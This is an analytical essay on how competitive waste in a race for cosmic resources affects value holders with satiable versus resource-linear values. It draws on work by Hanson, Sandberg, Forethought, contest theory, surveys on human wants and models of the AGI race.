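# Satiable and resource-linear values: what competitive waste costs different value holders

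## Two ways of valuing resources, and what competition can waste

Some people, states and AI systems have goals that a limited amount of matter and energy could almost fully satisfy. Others have goals that could absorb any amount, so doubling their resources would always double the value they get. This difference matters when several powers share the long-term future, because rivals who race or fight for resources use up part of what they are competing for. A loss that the first kind would hardly notice could deprive the second kind of half of everything it wanted.

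Suppose Ruth and Daniel each own a galaxy in a future where competition has destroyed half of all resources, including half of each of their galaxies. Ruth wants a good life for a community of a few million people, with health, safety, friends and things worth doing. Daniel wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. Ruth has lost almost nothing she cares about, because half a galaxy still holds tens of billions of stars and her community could live around one of them. Daniel has lost half of what he cares about, because the missing half would have supported as many happy lives as the half that remains.

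Ruth and Daniel are both value holders, meaning people, groups, states or AI systems that have goals and control resources, or might come to control them. Daniel's values are linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much to him at any scale. Ruth's values show diminishing returns, which means that each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Her values are also satiable, an extreme case in which a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils them. The word comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which uses the phrase "resource-satiable values" and gives an example. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. Even a government that cared only a little about poverty could then end it with a small share of its resources.

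Selfish people tend to have satiable values and generous people tend to have resource-linear ones, but there are exceptions both ways. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, MacAskill (2025) expects self-interested wants to level off quickly as people get richer and altruistic ones to level off slowly or not at all. But he also points out that a selfish person could want 2,000 blissful copies of himself exactly twice as much as 1,000, or could simply want to own more galaxies. Ruth is thinking of other people, but her values are satiable because she cares about a particular, finite community.

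*The value of moral diversity*, from the research organisation Forethought, draws a similar contrast. Its "easygoers" would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about what happens beyond it. Its "bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing beings.

Saying that one outcome is worth twice another requires a scale, which is usually based on gambles. In a chapter with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill gives extinction the value 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach the value 1. A future then has the value 0.3 for someone who would be equally happy with that future for certain or with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. On this scale, diminishing returns and reluctance to gamble are the same thing. Daniel would swap his galaxy for a 51% chance of two. Ruth might well refuse to swap hers for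 a 99% chance of every galaxy, because she would have a 1% chance of losing the community and the extra galaxies would bring her almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people feel as Ruth does about power, and would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none.

### How much there is to divide

Resources here means matter and energy on a cosmic scale, which a civilisation could use to make and run homes, machines and bodies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates how much of this anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, even a traveller who left today at the speed of light would never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region inside that limit, which Ord calls the affectable universe and which is also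 called the accessible universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Ord calculated 17.5 billion galaxies and rounded to 20 billion because astronomers do not know precisely how many there are.

Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit. If the fastest spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth as many. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be hopeless. The limit also assumes the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that a replacement without accelerating expansion would require a new analysis. These caveats have little effect on the comparison between Ruth and Daniel, which depends almost entirely on fractions of the total rather than its size.

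Ruth would call an ideal society a complete success even if it filled only the Milky Way and left the rest of the accessible universe empty. MacAskill calculates that, on linear values, the same society would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

### Divided power and the cost of rivalry

Under divided power, many value holders each control a share of resources, while under a single controller, one person or like-minded group controls all of them. Dividing power creates competition, which wastes resources. Waste, written d, is the fraction of resources that competition uses up without serving any purpose that anyone values. The fuel that competitors burn racing to arrive first would count, as would the matter they turn into weapons.

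A use of resources does not count as waste just because other people find it pointless. If someone covers a galaxy with shrines to himself, Daniel gets nothing from it, but the owner gets exactly what he wanted. The half in the opening example is a round number chosen for convenience. The evidence on how much a race for space might waste is a separate matter.

Advanced AI could concentrate power more than any ruler ever has. In the limiting case that Bostrom and colleagues describe, one nation, organisation or individual would control everything. Whether that would be worse than a divided but wasteful future depends partly on how much the rivals would waste by competing, and on what each value holder wanted the resources for.

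### The break-even level of waste

Consider a value holder with a fraction p of the world's power. Suppose that a single controller would be chosen by lottery, so that this holder gets everything with probability p and otherwise nothing. Under divided power, the holder is certain to get the share p, but competition wastes a fraction d of it, leaving p(1 − d). Without waste, the two arrangements give the holder the same resources on average. The question is how much waste it takes to cancel the advantage of certainty.

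How much a value holder loses to competitive waste depends on the shape of its values. Let the holder's value be x^a, where x is the fraction of all resources it ends up using and a is greater than 0 and at most 1. Values are linear when a is 1, and a lower a means faster diminishing returns. Doubling resources multiplies value by 2 when a is 1, by about 1.87 when a is 0.9 and by about 1.41 when a is 0.5. The rest is original arithmetic, not a result from the literature.

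The lottery is worth p × 1^a + (1 − p) × 0, which is simply p.

The sure share is worth (p(1 − d))^a.

Divided power is therefore better when (p(1 − d))^a > p. Raising both sides to the power 1/a gives p(1 − d) > p^(1/a), and dividing by p gives 1 − d > p^((1−a)/a). So divided power is better whenever d is below

d* = 1 − p^((1−a)/a)

This d* is the break-even waste, the level at which the holder is indifferent between divided power and a single controller. For a holder with 1% of the world's power, d* is as follows.

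| a | Value of a sure 1% share, no waste | Value of a 1% chance of everything | Break-even waste d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.010 | about 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 99% |

One per cent of the accessible universe is 200 million galaxies. The holder with a = 0.5 would still be as well off as in the lottery if competition left it only 2 million of them. The linear holder is indifferent between this share and the lottery if competition wastes nothing, and prefers the lottery if even one galaxy is wasted.

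The middle row may be surprising. Values with a = 0.9 are very nearly linear, yet their holder would accept losing two-fifths of everything. This is because the lottery spans a hundredfold range, from a 1% share to the whole, and a slight bend in the curve adds up over that range. For a holder with half of the world's power, the range is only twofold, and break-even waste at a = 0.9 falls to about 7%. For a holder with one millionth, it rises to nearly 80%. At a = 1, it is zero whatever the holder's share.

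As a falls towards 0, d* approaches 100% for any holder without total power. Ruth belongs roughly there, although no single a describes her exactly. Her value climbs steeply until the community has what it needs and then stays flat, whereas x^a keeps rising slightly forever.

The closest published calculation is in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take nearly all future resources. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to either country, so the gamble is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000. Forethought uses this difference to argue for early power-sharing deals and does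 not discuss waste, but by the same figures, rivalry could destroy 98% of each country's half before the split became no better than the gamble.

### What the measure assumes

The lottery has to be fair, with each holder's chance of winning equal to the share it would have had under divided power. Real struggles for control may not be fair, and whether a holder with linear values prefers one depends on its odds of winning. If Daniel would hold 1% of a divided world but had only a 0.5% chance of winning a contest for all of it, he would prefer sharing even if it wasted up to 50% of the resources. With a 2% chance, he would prefer the contest even if sharing wasted nothing.

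Under this measure, losers also get nothing. A winner might leave them something, which would make certainty worth less. In a second example from Forethought, two people each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25, and each values resources at their square root (a = 0.5). The gamble is worth 7.5 to each of them, the same as 56.25 units for certain, and an equal split would give each 62.5. Waste of only 10% cancels the benefit of splitting, compared with 50% if the loser got nothing. Ruth's case is even more sensitive to what losers get, because a winner who cared even slightly about her community could satisfy her with a negligible amount of resources.

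The formula also deducts the same fraction from every share for waste. In an actual race, the losses might fall mostly on those who took part, or mostly on those who did not. A holder who declines to race saves fuel but may lose its galaxies to someone faster.

The formula also leaves out trade, because it doesn't count the value a holder gets from what others do with their shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. All of them have linear values, and each cares a thousand times more about simulations of himself than about some good that everybody shares. Acting separately, they all make simulations. If they agree to fund the shared good together, each gets a million times as much of something he values a thousandth as highly, so he is a thousand times better off. Where people could strike and enforce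 such a bargain, linear holders would have reason to accept a great deal of waste, far more than the zero in the table.

Finally, the measure scores each holder against its own best outcome, in which it controls everything and wastes nothing. By this measure, Daniel loses half of what he could have had and Ruth loses almost nothing. The measure can't be used to judge whether Daniel's loss is bigger than some loss of Ruth's, because that requires comparing losses across different moral views, which is a harder problem. It also leaves out fairness and legitimacy, which Forethought counts among the reasons to oppose extreme concentrations of power, whatever happens to the galaxies. The value holders considered later do not fit these assumptions, and for some of them the answer changes sign.

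## How much a race for space might waste

The idea that rivals could waste most of the universe's resources in a race to claim them comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson wanted to know why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so he worked out how colonists would behave after a long period of expansion without rules. His argument is narrower than the title suggests, and later work on the physics points to much less waste.

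### Hanson's frontier

In Hanson's model, colonists spread by launching seeds, which are craft carrying what is needed to start a new colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and its colony grows there until it launches seeds of its own. Seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so no police force could reach an unclaimed oasis ahead of them to enforce a claim, and whoever lands first owns it.

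Suppose colonists want different things, and distance leaves each colony free to do as it likes. Some will spread faster than others. After enough generations, only the descendants of the fastest will remain at the leading edge, whatever most colonists would have preferred.

This pressure continues until the colonies at the edge have nothing to spare. If each of them regularly founded two more, a colony could launch its seeds slightly sooner or farther and still found slightly more than one. Its descendants would multiply slowly but pull ahead to become the new leading edge. Hanson shows that this stops only when each colony founds one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches. Each colony then puts everything it has gathered by launch day into the launch facility and the seeds. A colony that kept something back for its own comfort would launch fewer seeds and fall behind.

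In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson considers when people could still prevent such a race. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, a later, richer fleet can overtake anyone who sets off against the rules. As growth slows, punishing rule-breakers gets harder. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, nobody behind them can influence what they do. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants, and he doesn't present the analysis as a forecast.

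Neither work estimates what fraction of all resources the race would use up. It could be tiny, because colonies at the frontier move on too quickly to use most of what they land on. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a colony that caught all of its light for a thousand years before launching would use only a ten-millionth of the light the star emits in its lifetime. Hanson's model predicts large regions of unused resources behind the frontier, where the few stragglers would rather catch up than start slow projects. The waste is large only if colonists can quickly turn most of a star's matter into usable energy, and the model leaves open whether they can.

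### Racing first and using resources later

Selection for speed doesn't have to favor an expansionist, a value holder that wants to spread for its own sake, over someone like Daniel, who wants to fill galaxies with happy lives. Daniel can race in the same way. His probes can copy themselves and move on at top speed until they have reached the farthest galaxies they can, and only then start making happy lives.

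Daniel's probes must carry only one extra thing, the instructions to do this. Any probe that can cross space and build a colony already needs an AI system, star charts and a huge technical library, perhaps many billions of gigabytes in all. The instructions might add a billionth to that. Fuel, engines and shielding probably weigh far more than the memory, so the probe might be only a trillionth slower. Over 10 billion light years it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive about four days late. Ordinary bad luck, such as a collision on the way, would delay it far more. The instructions needn't describe a happy life, because they could just be to obey orders that follow later.

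Ord calculated that the expansion of space puts everything more than 16.5 billion light years away out of reach, so the race is too short for this handicap to build up. In an endless race, Daniel's probes would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and faster rivals would have surrounded them. The limit on distance also gives selection fewer generations to act on. Selection needs variation too, which would come from errors in the probes' instructions, but a probe can correct nearly all of these by comparing several copies.

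The end of the race matters most for waste. Rivals burn resources to reach places that someone else would otherwise take. Once no unclaimed galaxy remains within reach, burning a galaxy gains nothing, and anyone who values using resources will use it instead. Colonists also reach the most galaxies late in the race, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If they spread evenly outwards from Earth, about half of all the galaxies they ever reached would lie in the last fifth of the journey. Well before that, racers like Daniel would give up the most extravagant measures, such as dismantling a whole solar system for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting a rocket to the frontier.

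Hanson has accepted much of this, including that colonists who start with a large share of the frontier could end up with a large share of whatever the race leaves unburned. To do so, they would have to compete as aggressively as everybody else and start using a place only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the outcome. He adds that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Few people have that much patience, but it might be easier to build into a probe.

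The argument is stronger on who would win the race than on how much the competitors would burn. Daniel would burn a nearby star cluster himself if that secured him more resources elsewhere, and he might have to do so to compete with a determined expansionist. How much he would burn depends on how many resources it takes to go faster and how much he would gain from the extra speed.

### The price of speed

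The kinetic energy of a probe is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light, v is its speed and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A probe travelling at 0.999c has about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one of the same mass travelling at 0.99c. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster probe arrives about 9 million years sooner.

Stopping takes still more resources. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the minimum launch mass of a probe that brakes with its own rocket. Even with a perfect rocket, which turns all of its fuel into light, the probe's launch mass must be about 20 times that of its payload to stop from γ = 10. Combining this formula with the one for kinetic energy shows that delivering one tonne uses 1/(1 − v/c) tonnes of matter in total, counting the payload, the braking fuel and the matter that supplies the launch energy (original arithmetic,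 like the table below).

| Speed | Launch energy per tonne launched, in tonnes of matter converted | Total matter used per tonne delivered | Arrival behind a light beam after a billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 100 tonnes | 10 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1,000 tonnes | 1 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 10,000 tonnes | 100,000 years |
| 0.99999c | 223 | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 years |

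Each extra nine in a ship's speed, such as going from 0.99c to 0.999c, takes ten times as much fuel and saves a tenth as much time as the nine before it. That doesn't stop a race, because a rival who arrives a thousand years earlier still gets the galaxy. But the fuel needed is small compared with the galaxies it could reach. At 0.99999c, the Sun's mass would be enough to deliver a tonne to each of the 20 billion accessible galaxies a trillion times over.

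Beyond some speed, using more energy also stops helping, because the probe would not survive the trip. At these speeds a grain of dust explodes on impact, and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that a cube-shaped probe one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at γ of about 12, or 99.7% of the speed of light. Long, thin probes could go faster, but anything built from ordinary matter has some limit. Colonists would need relatively little matter to reach it. A single solar system has enough for γ = 2, and even a limit as extreme as γ = 100 million would require gathering matter from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2.

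Sandberg also considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. The richer one wins because it can send the same probes to the same places with more energy. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but if the richer group can see this, it can do the same. So when both sides can see what the other is doing and one is clearly stronger, the weaker side has little reason to use resources on a contest it will lose.

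Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with two exceptions. One is when both sides are already at the speed limit. Arriving first is then partly luck, and each extra probe is another chance to do so, so rivals could spend any amount of resources on probes.

The other exception is using resources too early. The universe is cooling, and a civilisation can do far more computing with the same energy when its surroundings are colder. Sandberg notes that using resources too soon can reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. A patient owner would store them unless it expected others to take them.

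It is unclear how much owners would have to fear robbery. Sandberg assumes that nobody would try it, because an owner could destroy the resources before an invader got any benefit. Hanson likewise assumes that defending a settled oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one. But if defence took a fifth of what an attacker uses, a holder with an equally rich and hostile neighbour would still have to keep a fifth of its resources in reserve. The chance that a war kills everyone is a separate danger, which is not included in d.

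### Does spending more win more?

In 2026, AI safety writers Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt argued over how much a race for space might waste, in the discussion of the post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group can keep its share of the future by copying whatever its rivals do with their resources. It works when the total to be shared is fixed, but Dai objected that a race for space changes the total.

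Greenblatt guessed that even rivals who made no deal would use up only a small fraction of resources, because a small fraction is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously. He also expected rivals to strike a deal fairly easily, since he thinks few of them would value expansion for its own sake.

Dai replied with an AI-written argument that matched Dai's own understanding. On this argument, the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light, and braking takes still more fuel, so racers would have to turn almost all the matter around them into propulsion. Another participant objected that once probes are close enough to the speed of light, extra speed gives no meaningful advantage. Dai accepted that the argument wasn't conclusive. The table above shows why, since the energy needed per probe climbs steeply but starts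 so low that it would use up very little of a star.

Dai then considered sending more ships, including warships as escorts, instead of faster ones. This scenario assumed that ships can cross only about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that colonists can quickly turn a star's mass into energy, for instance by feeding it to small black holes. Under those assumptions, colonies in the middle of the accessible universe would keep finding new targets worth using up their own galaxies for.

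Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Sandberg is about how far colonisers can travel in one trip. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, so colonisation takes many short hops, and each colony becomes fuel for the next. Sandberg builds on earlier work in which a small part of one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy. If that is possible, the race ends within a generation or two of probes, before anyone has many galaxies to burn as fuel.

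Dai raised another way that dividing resources could lose value, even if nobody races. The waste heat a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. To someone who wants as much computing as possible, two equal black holes might therefore be worth only half as much as one made from the same total matter. But distance limits how much matter anyone could bring together, and two owners could agree to share one black hole.

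### Dai's toy contest

Dai used a small model to show how a race could burn a large share. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can use up part of what it owns as effort, and they split the second galaxy in proportion to the effort they put in. If one player spends s and the other spends t, the first ends up with

(0.5 − s) + s/(s + t)

Spending slightly more uses up that amount and raises the player's share of the second galaxy at the rate t/(s + t)². The player gains by spending more until this rate falls to 1. The players are identical, so s = t, the rate is 1/(4s), and each spends 0.25. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. Without the contest, each would have had a whole galaxy. The contest wastes half a galaxy out of two, so d is 25%.

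Neither player can safely be the only one to stop spending. If one spends nothing, the other takes the whole second galaxy by spending very little and finishes with almost 1.5.

The 25% figure depends on the rules, and changing them shows what determines it. The variations below are original calculations unless a source is named.

Under Dai's rule, a player who spends twice as much as the other gets twice as large a share. If the shares are instead proportional to s^r and t^r, where r measures how strongly extra spending affects the result, each player spends r/4. With r = 0.5, d is 12.5%. With r = 2, both players spend everything they own and d is 50%. Greenblatt's view that extra spending hardly helps corresponds to a very low r. An r of 0.04, for example, would give a d of 1%. A race in which the faster ship takes everything has a high r until both sides reach the speed limit.

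More rivals also mean more waste. Under Dai's original rule, ten players who each own a tenth of the first galaxy waste 45% of the total. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a study of contest design, gives a general formula, which implies that k equal rivals use up (k − 1)/k of the prize under this rule. It also shows that when r is 2 or more, they use up the whole prize, however many they are. Waste also rises when players take turns. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten players who move one after another use up nearly the whole prize, whereas players who move at the same time do so only in very large numbers.

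A bigger prize can mean a smaller fraction lost. If Dai's two players compete for ten unclaimed galaxies instead of one, they burn everything they own, but that is only one galaxy out of eleven, or 9%. The loss in this version is never more than a third, which happens when two galaxies are at stake. The ten-galaxy case resembles the start of a race for space, when rivals hold one solar system and nearly everything else is unclaimed. But each winner then has five galaxies to burn in the next round. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests fought over many rounds and proves that rivals never use up the whole prize if the contest can end after a finite number of rounds. However, the upper limit on what they use rises towards the whole prize as the shortest possible contest gets longer. A race run in many short stages could therefore burn much more than a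 race run in one.

### Who races

In Dai's contest, effort secures a definite share of the second galaxy, so a player whose values show diminishing returns spends exactly as much as a linear one, because both want the largest total they can get. If effort instead secured a chance of winning the whole second galaxy, risk aversion would slightly reduce spending. Two players who value resources at their square root (a = 0.5) would each spend about 0.22 instead of 0.25.

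A player who is already satisfied has no reason to compete. Ruth's community fits around one star, so if she owned half a galaxy, she would have no reason to spend any of it on a second galaxy. Daniel would win that galaxy from her with very little effort, and d would be close to zero, whereas against another Daniel he would use up a quarter of a galaxy, half of what he started with.

The same thing happens in larger groups, for example when ten holders each own a tenth of the first galaxy and some of them are satisfied.

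| Holders who race, out of ten | What each racer spends | Waste d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a token amount | almost 0% |
| 2 | all it owns | 10% |
| 5 | all it owns | 25% |
| 10 | nine-tenths of what it owns | 45% |

Waste depends on how many holders still want more, and holders with resource-linear values always do. A world with one ambitious power among many contented ones might waste almost nothing, although that power would take nearly everything unclaimed. The contented powers might still spend something on defence if they feared it would try to take their share too.

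This also means that the holders who cause the waste lose the most from it. Two Daniels would each gain a quarter of a galaxy from an enforceable treaty, which supports Greenblatt's expectation that rivals would negotiate. Hanson's warning about timing applies to them too, since a treaty would do little once the ships are beyond anyone's reach.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The value holders considered later face three levels of waste: 1%, 25% and 90%. These are round numbers chosen to span the published views, not measurements.

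A d of 1% represents the view that Greenblatt tentatively holds and Sandberg's calculations support. Probes need few resources to reach their speed limit, and a few launches cover most of the accessible universe, after which there is nothing left to race for. The physics of speed supports this end of the range.

The middle value is the result of Dai's contest, and the variations show that it could easily be 10% or 45% instead. The middle value would fit a future in which a few comparable powers compete more on number of ships than on speed, and fail to agree on how to divide what they find.

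At 90%, racers use up almost everything around them, as in the AI-written argument that Dai endorsed. Hanson's title suggests the same, although Hanson never gave a figure. This outcome requires short hops, quick ways of turning stars into energy, no enforceable deal, and many racers who keep burning until late in the race. Because it needs all of these, it is the least likely of the three, but one of Sandberg's exceptions would be enough to push the waste above 90%. If fear of rivals led owners to use their resources now, and so lose a factor of 10^30, d would be effectively 100% for anyone who had hoped to spend them in a colder universe.

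## People who would be content with a small part of the universe

Ruth wants a flourishing human society and cares little about distant galaxies. If 10 billion people divided the accessible universe's 20 billion galaxies equally, each person would get two galaxies, or about 200 billion stars, assuming about 100 billion stars per galaxy. Even if competition wasted 99% of the stars, which is more than the highest of the three estimates, each person would still have about 2 billion.

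To see how much that loss matters to Ruth, we can model her value as x/(x + k), where x is the number of star systems she has and k is the number that would half satisfy her. Her value approaches 1 as x grows. If k is 1, Ruth is quite demanding, because a whole star system takes her only halfway to everything she wants, and she needs 99 of them to get 99% of the way.

With 200 billion star systems, Ruth falls short of the maximum by about 5 parts in a trillion. With 2 billion, she falls short by about 5 parts in 10 billion, nearly all of it due to the waste. She would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to recover the 99% lost to waste. Daniel, whose values are linear in resources, would accept a 98% risk.

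### Fair shares and grabbing

People who want this little also have less reason to fight over shares. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, by the engineer Eric Drexler, makes this argument by imagining two rivals dividing a total. If the total is fixed, whatever one gains, the other loses. If it grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab more than a fair share. If it grows a thousandfold, getting 90% instead of 50% matters much less than getting a decent share at all.

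Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. The table below works through the example with original calculations using natural logarithms. Each rival starts with half of the total. The last column gives the chance of a fight at which grabbing would be no better than sharing, assuming a fight leaves the grabber with no gain.

| Growth of the total | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Chance of a fight that cancels the advantage of grabbing |
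|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| A thousandfold | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8% |

With modest growth, a rival might reasonably accept a more than even chance of a fight, but with huge growth an 8% chance is enough to deter him. If the fight would destroy what he already has, a smaller chance would deter him.

The logarithm is a weak point in the argument, though. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 90% is worth the same 0.59 however large the total is. Drexler recognises this in a note. Most people would care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about going from $100 million to $200 million, although a logarithm treats the two steps as equal. Such values are satiable, and they make the argument far stronger. If Ruth had satiable values and were splitting the accessible universe with one other person, a chance of ruin of about 1 in 2 billion trillion would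 be enough to stop her from trying for 90%.

The argument also assumes that people see the growth coming and make one decision about all of it. A thousandfold expansion is about 17 successive expansions of 50%, and rivals who bargained over each separately would face the situation in the first row of the table 17 times. Some wants also don't fade as everyone gets richer. Drexler thinks great wealth would weaken people's wish to be better off than their neighbours, but that the wish for power over others remains a problem. He also expects that a poorer party could defend itself against a much richer one, though he defers the full argument.

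### What people seem to want today

Research on income gives some support to the idea that most people are like Ruth. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) reviews studies finding that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth about a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. Vallstrom suggests that advanced civilisations may therefore have no reason to settle whole galaxies, which would explain why astronomers see none. But a few civilisations that did want to keep expanding would be enough to settle the galaxies we can see.

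A logarithmic curve flattens much more slowly than Ruth's and never stops rising. A comfortable life today uses about 10 kilowatts, while two galaxies of Sun-like stars give off nearly 10^38 watts, which is about 113 doublings more. Wasting 99% of that energy removes between six and seven doublings, so a person with logarithmic values would lose about 6% of everything gained beyond today's level, rather than 5 parts in 10 billion. Income studies can't show which curve is right on that scale, because incomes from $500 to $500,000 a year span only ten doublings.

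A more direct approach is to ask people how much would be enough. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made someone the richest person in the world. Fewer than a quarter chose the top amount and most chose $10 million or less, the two psychologists write in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. Most people chose $10 million or less in 86% of the countries, according to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*.

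Some economists responded by citing older work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used 16 years of American survey data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. Bain and Bongiorno later objected, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, that this work used highly selective parts of the data. Another difficulty is that people answering such questions can only price what money buys now. Nobody in 2022 could buy a longer life, a new kind of body or a planet, and someone who found $10 million plenty might want far more once these were for sale.

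The survey also asked about people's own lives, whereas Ruth's wants concern a whole society. The closest evidence on wants like hers comes from a series of experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022). In one of them, 789 American adults compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years. About half of the participants read that everyone in both civilisations would be happy, with lives full of bliss and joy. The two differed only in size, with ten times as many people in the larger one. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages and gave each civilisation several Earth-like planets. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

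The average answer was 5.1 when participants compared 1,000 people with 10,000, a clear preference for the larger civilisation. It was 4.3 for 1 million against 10 million, and fell to 3.7 for 1 billion against 10 billion, where participants slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million, about what Ruth has in mind.

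On average, these people's values rise less than linearly with population and eventually fall, but this is limited evidence about how they would value galaxies. Some participants still worried about crowding. The question also didn't specify whether other humans lived elsewhere, so a person could want many separate civilisations of 1.5 million each, and might value each additional one equally. Participants also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the last comparison. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears in which 46% of participants thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, but only 35% thought so when the lives were merely good. Spears found that the answers depended on how he asked the question.

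Careful thought may also move people towards larger numbers. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues offered a choice between 1,000 people with perfect happiness and a billion people half as happy. Participants told to answer from the gut preferred the small civilisation, averaging 2.9 on a 7-point scale. Participants told to think long and hard still leaned towards it, but their average of 3.6 was much closer to indifference.

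Forethought suggests that most people today care little about very distant galaxies, but that they might want more if they had more resources or more time to reflect. Even if they didn't, and only the quarter who chose $100 billion had linear values, a population of 10 billion would include up to 2.5 billion people who might race for resources.

### Losing a share and losing everything

The calculation for Ruth covers a loss in which every share shrinks but everybody lives. Conflict can also kill people, and Ruth's modest wants wouldn't protect her from that.

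| What happens | Loss to Daniel | Loss to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals burn half of all galaxies | 50% | about 5 parts in a trillion |
| A 5% chance that conflict kills everyone | 5% | about 5% |
| Both | 52.5% | about 5% |

Ruth has so much to spare that she would give up far more than Daniel for safety. Suppose a treaty cut the chance of ruin from 5% to 4%, but enforcing it with inspectors and guards used up resources. Daniel would accept the treaty if it used up no more than about 1% of what he had. Ruth would accept it even if it left her with only 95 of her 200 billion star systems.

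So she mainly needs to know whether competition would put everyone's lives at risk. The nearest thing to a model of this is *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which concerns companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

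The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out will suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A firm that could credibly commit to going slower would lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them could end up better off.

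How large the effect could be depends on numbers that nobody knows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models one scenario in which three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three keep to a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The extra time helps because safety research accumulates, and in the model a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

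Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate. But both versions have the same three labs, and the danger comes from unregulated competition between them. If many powers can agree on limits, Ruth does not have to choose between having many powers and being safe. In the model, one lab acting alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway.

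Dividing power among very many people brings a different danger, because one of them might want to destroy everything. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be "destroyers", who would wreck most of the value of the future if they could. Even at the lower rate, 10 billion people would include about 100 destroyers. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that any one person could do so much damage. Others would probably see the danger in advance, and could refuse to let anyone leave the Solar System without a verifiable commitment.

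Waste that kills nobody can also harm Ruth if it happens in the Solar System. The Solar System is only about 5 parts in 10^22 of the accessible universe, so rivals could burn all of it without visibly changing d. They would also start there. Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* explains that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light years of Earth, which makes it the obvious raw material for anyone building enormous computers. One reader replied that most people will want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that if humans stayed in power, they would probably leave the Sun alone.

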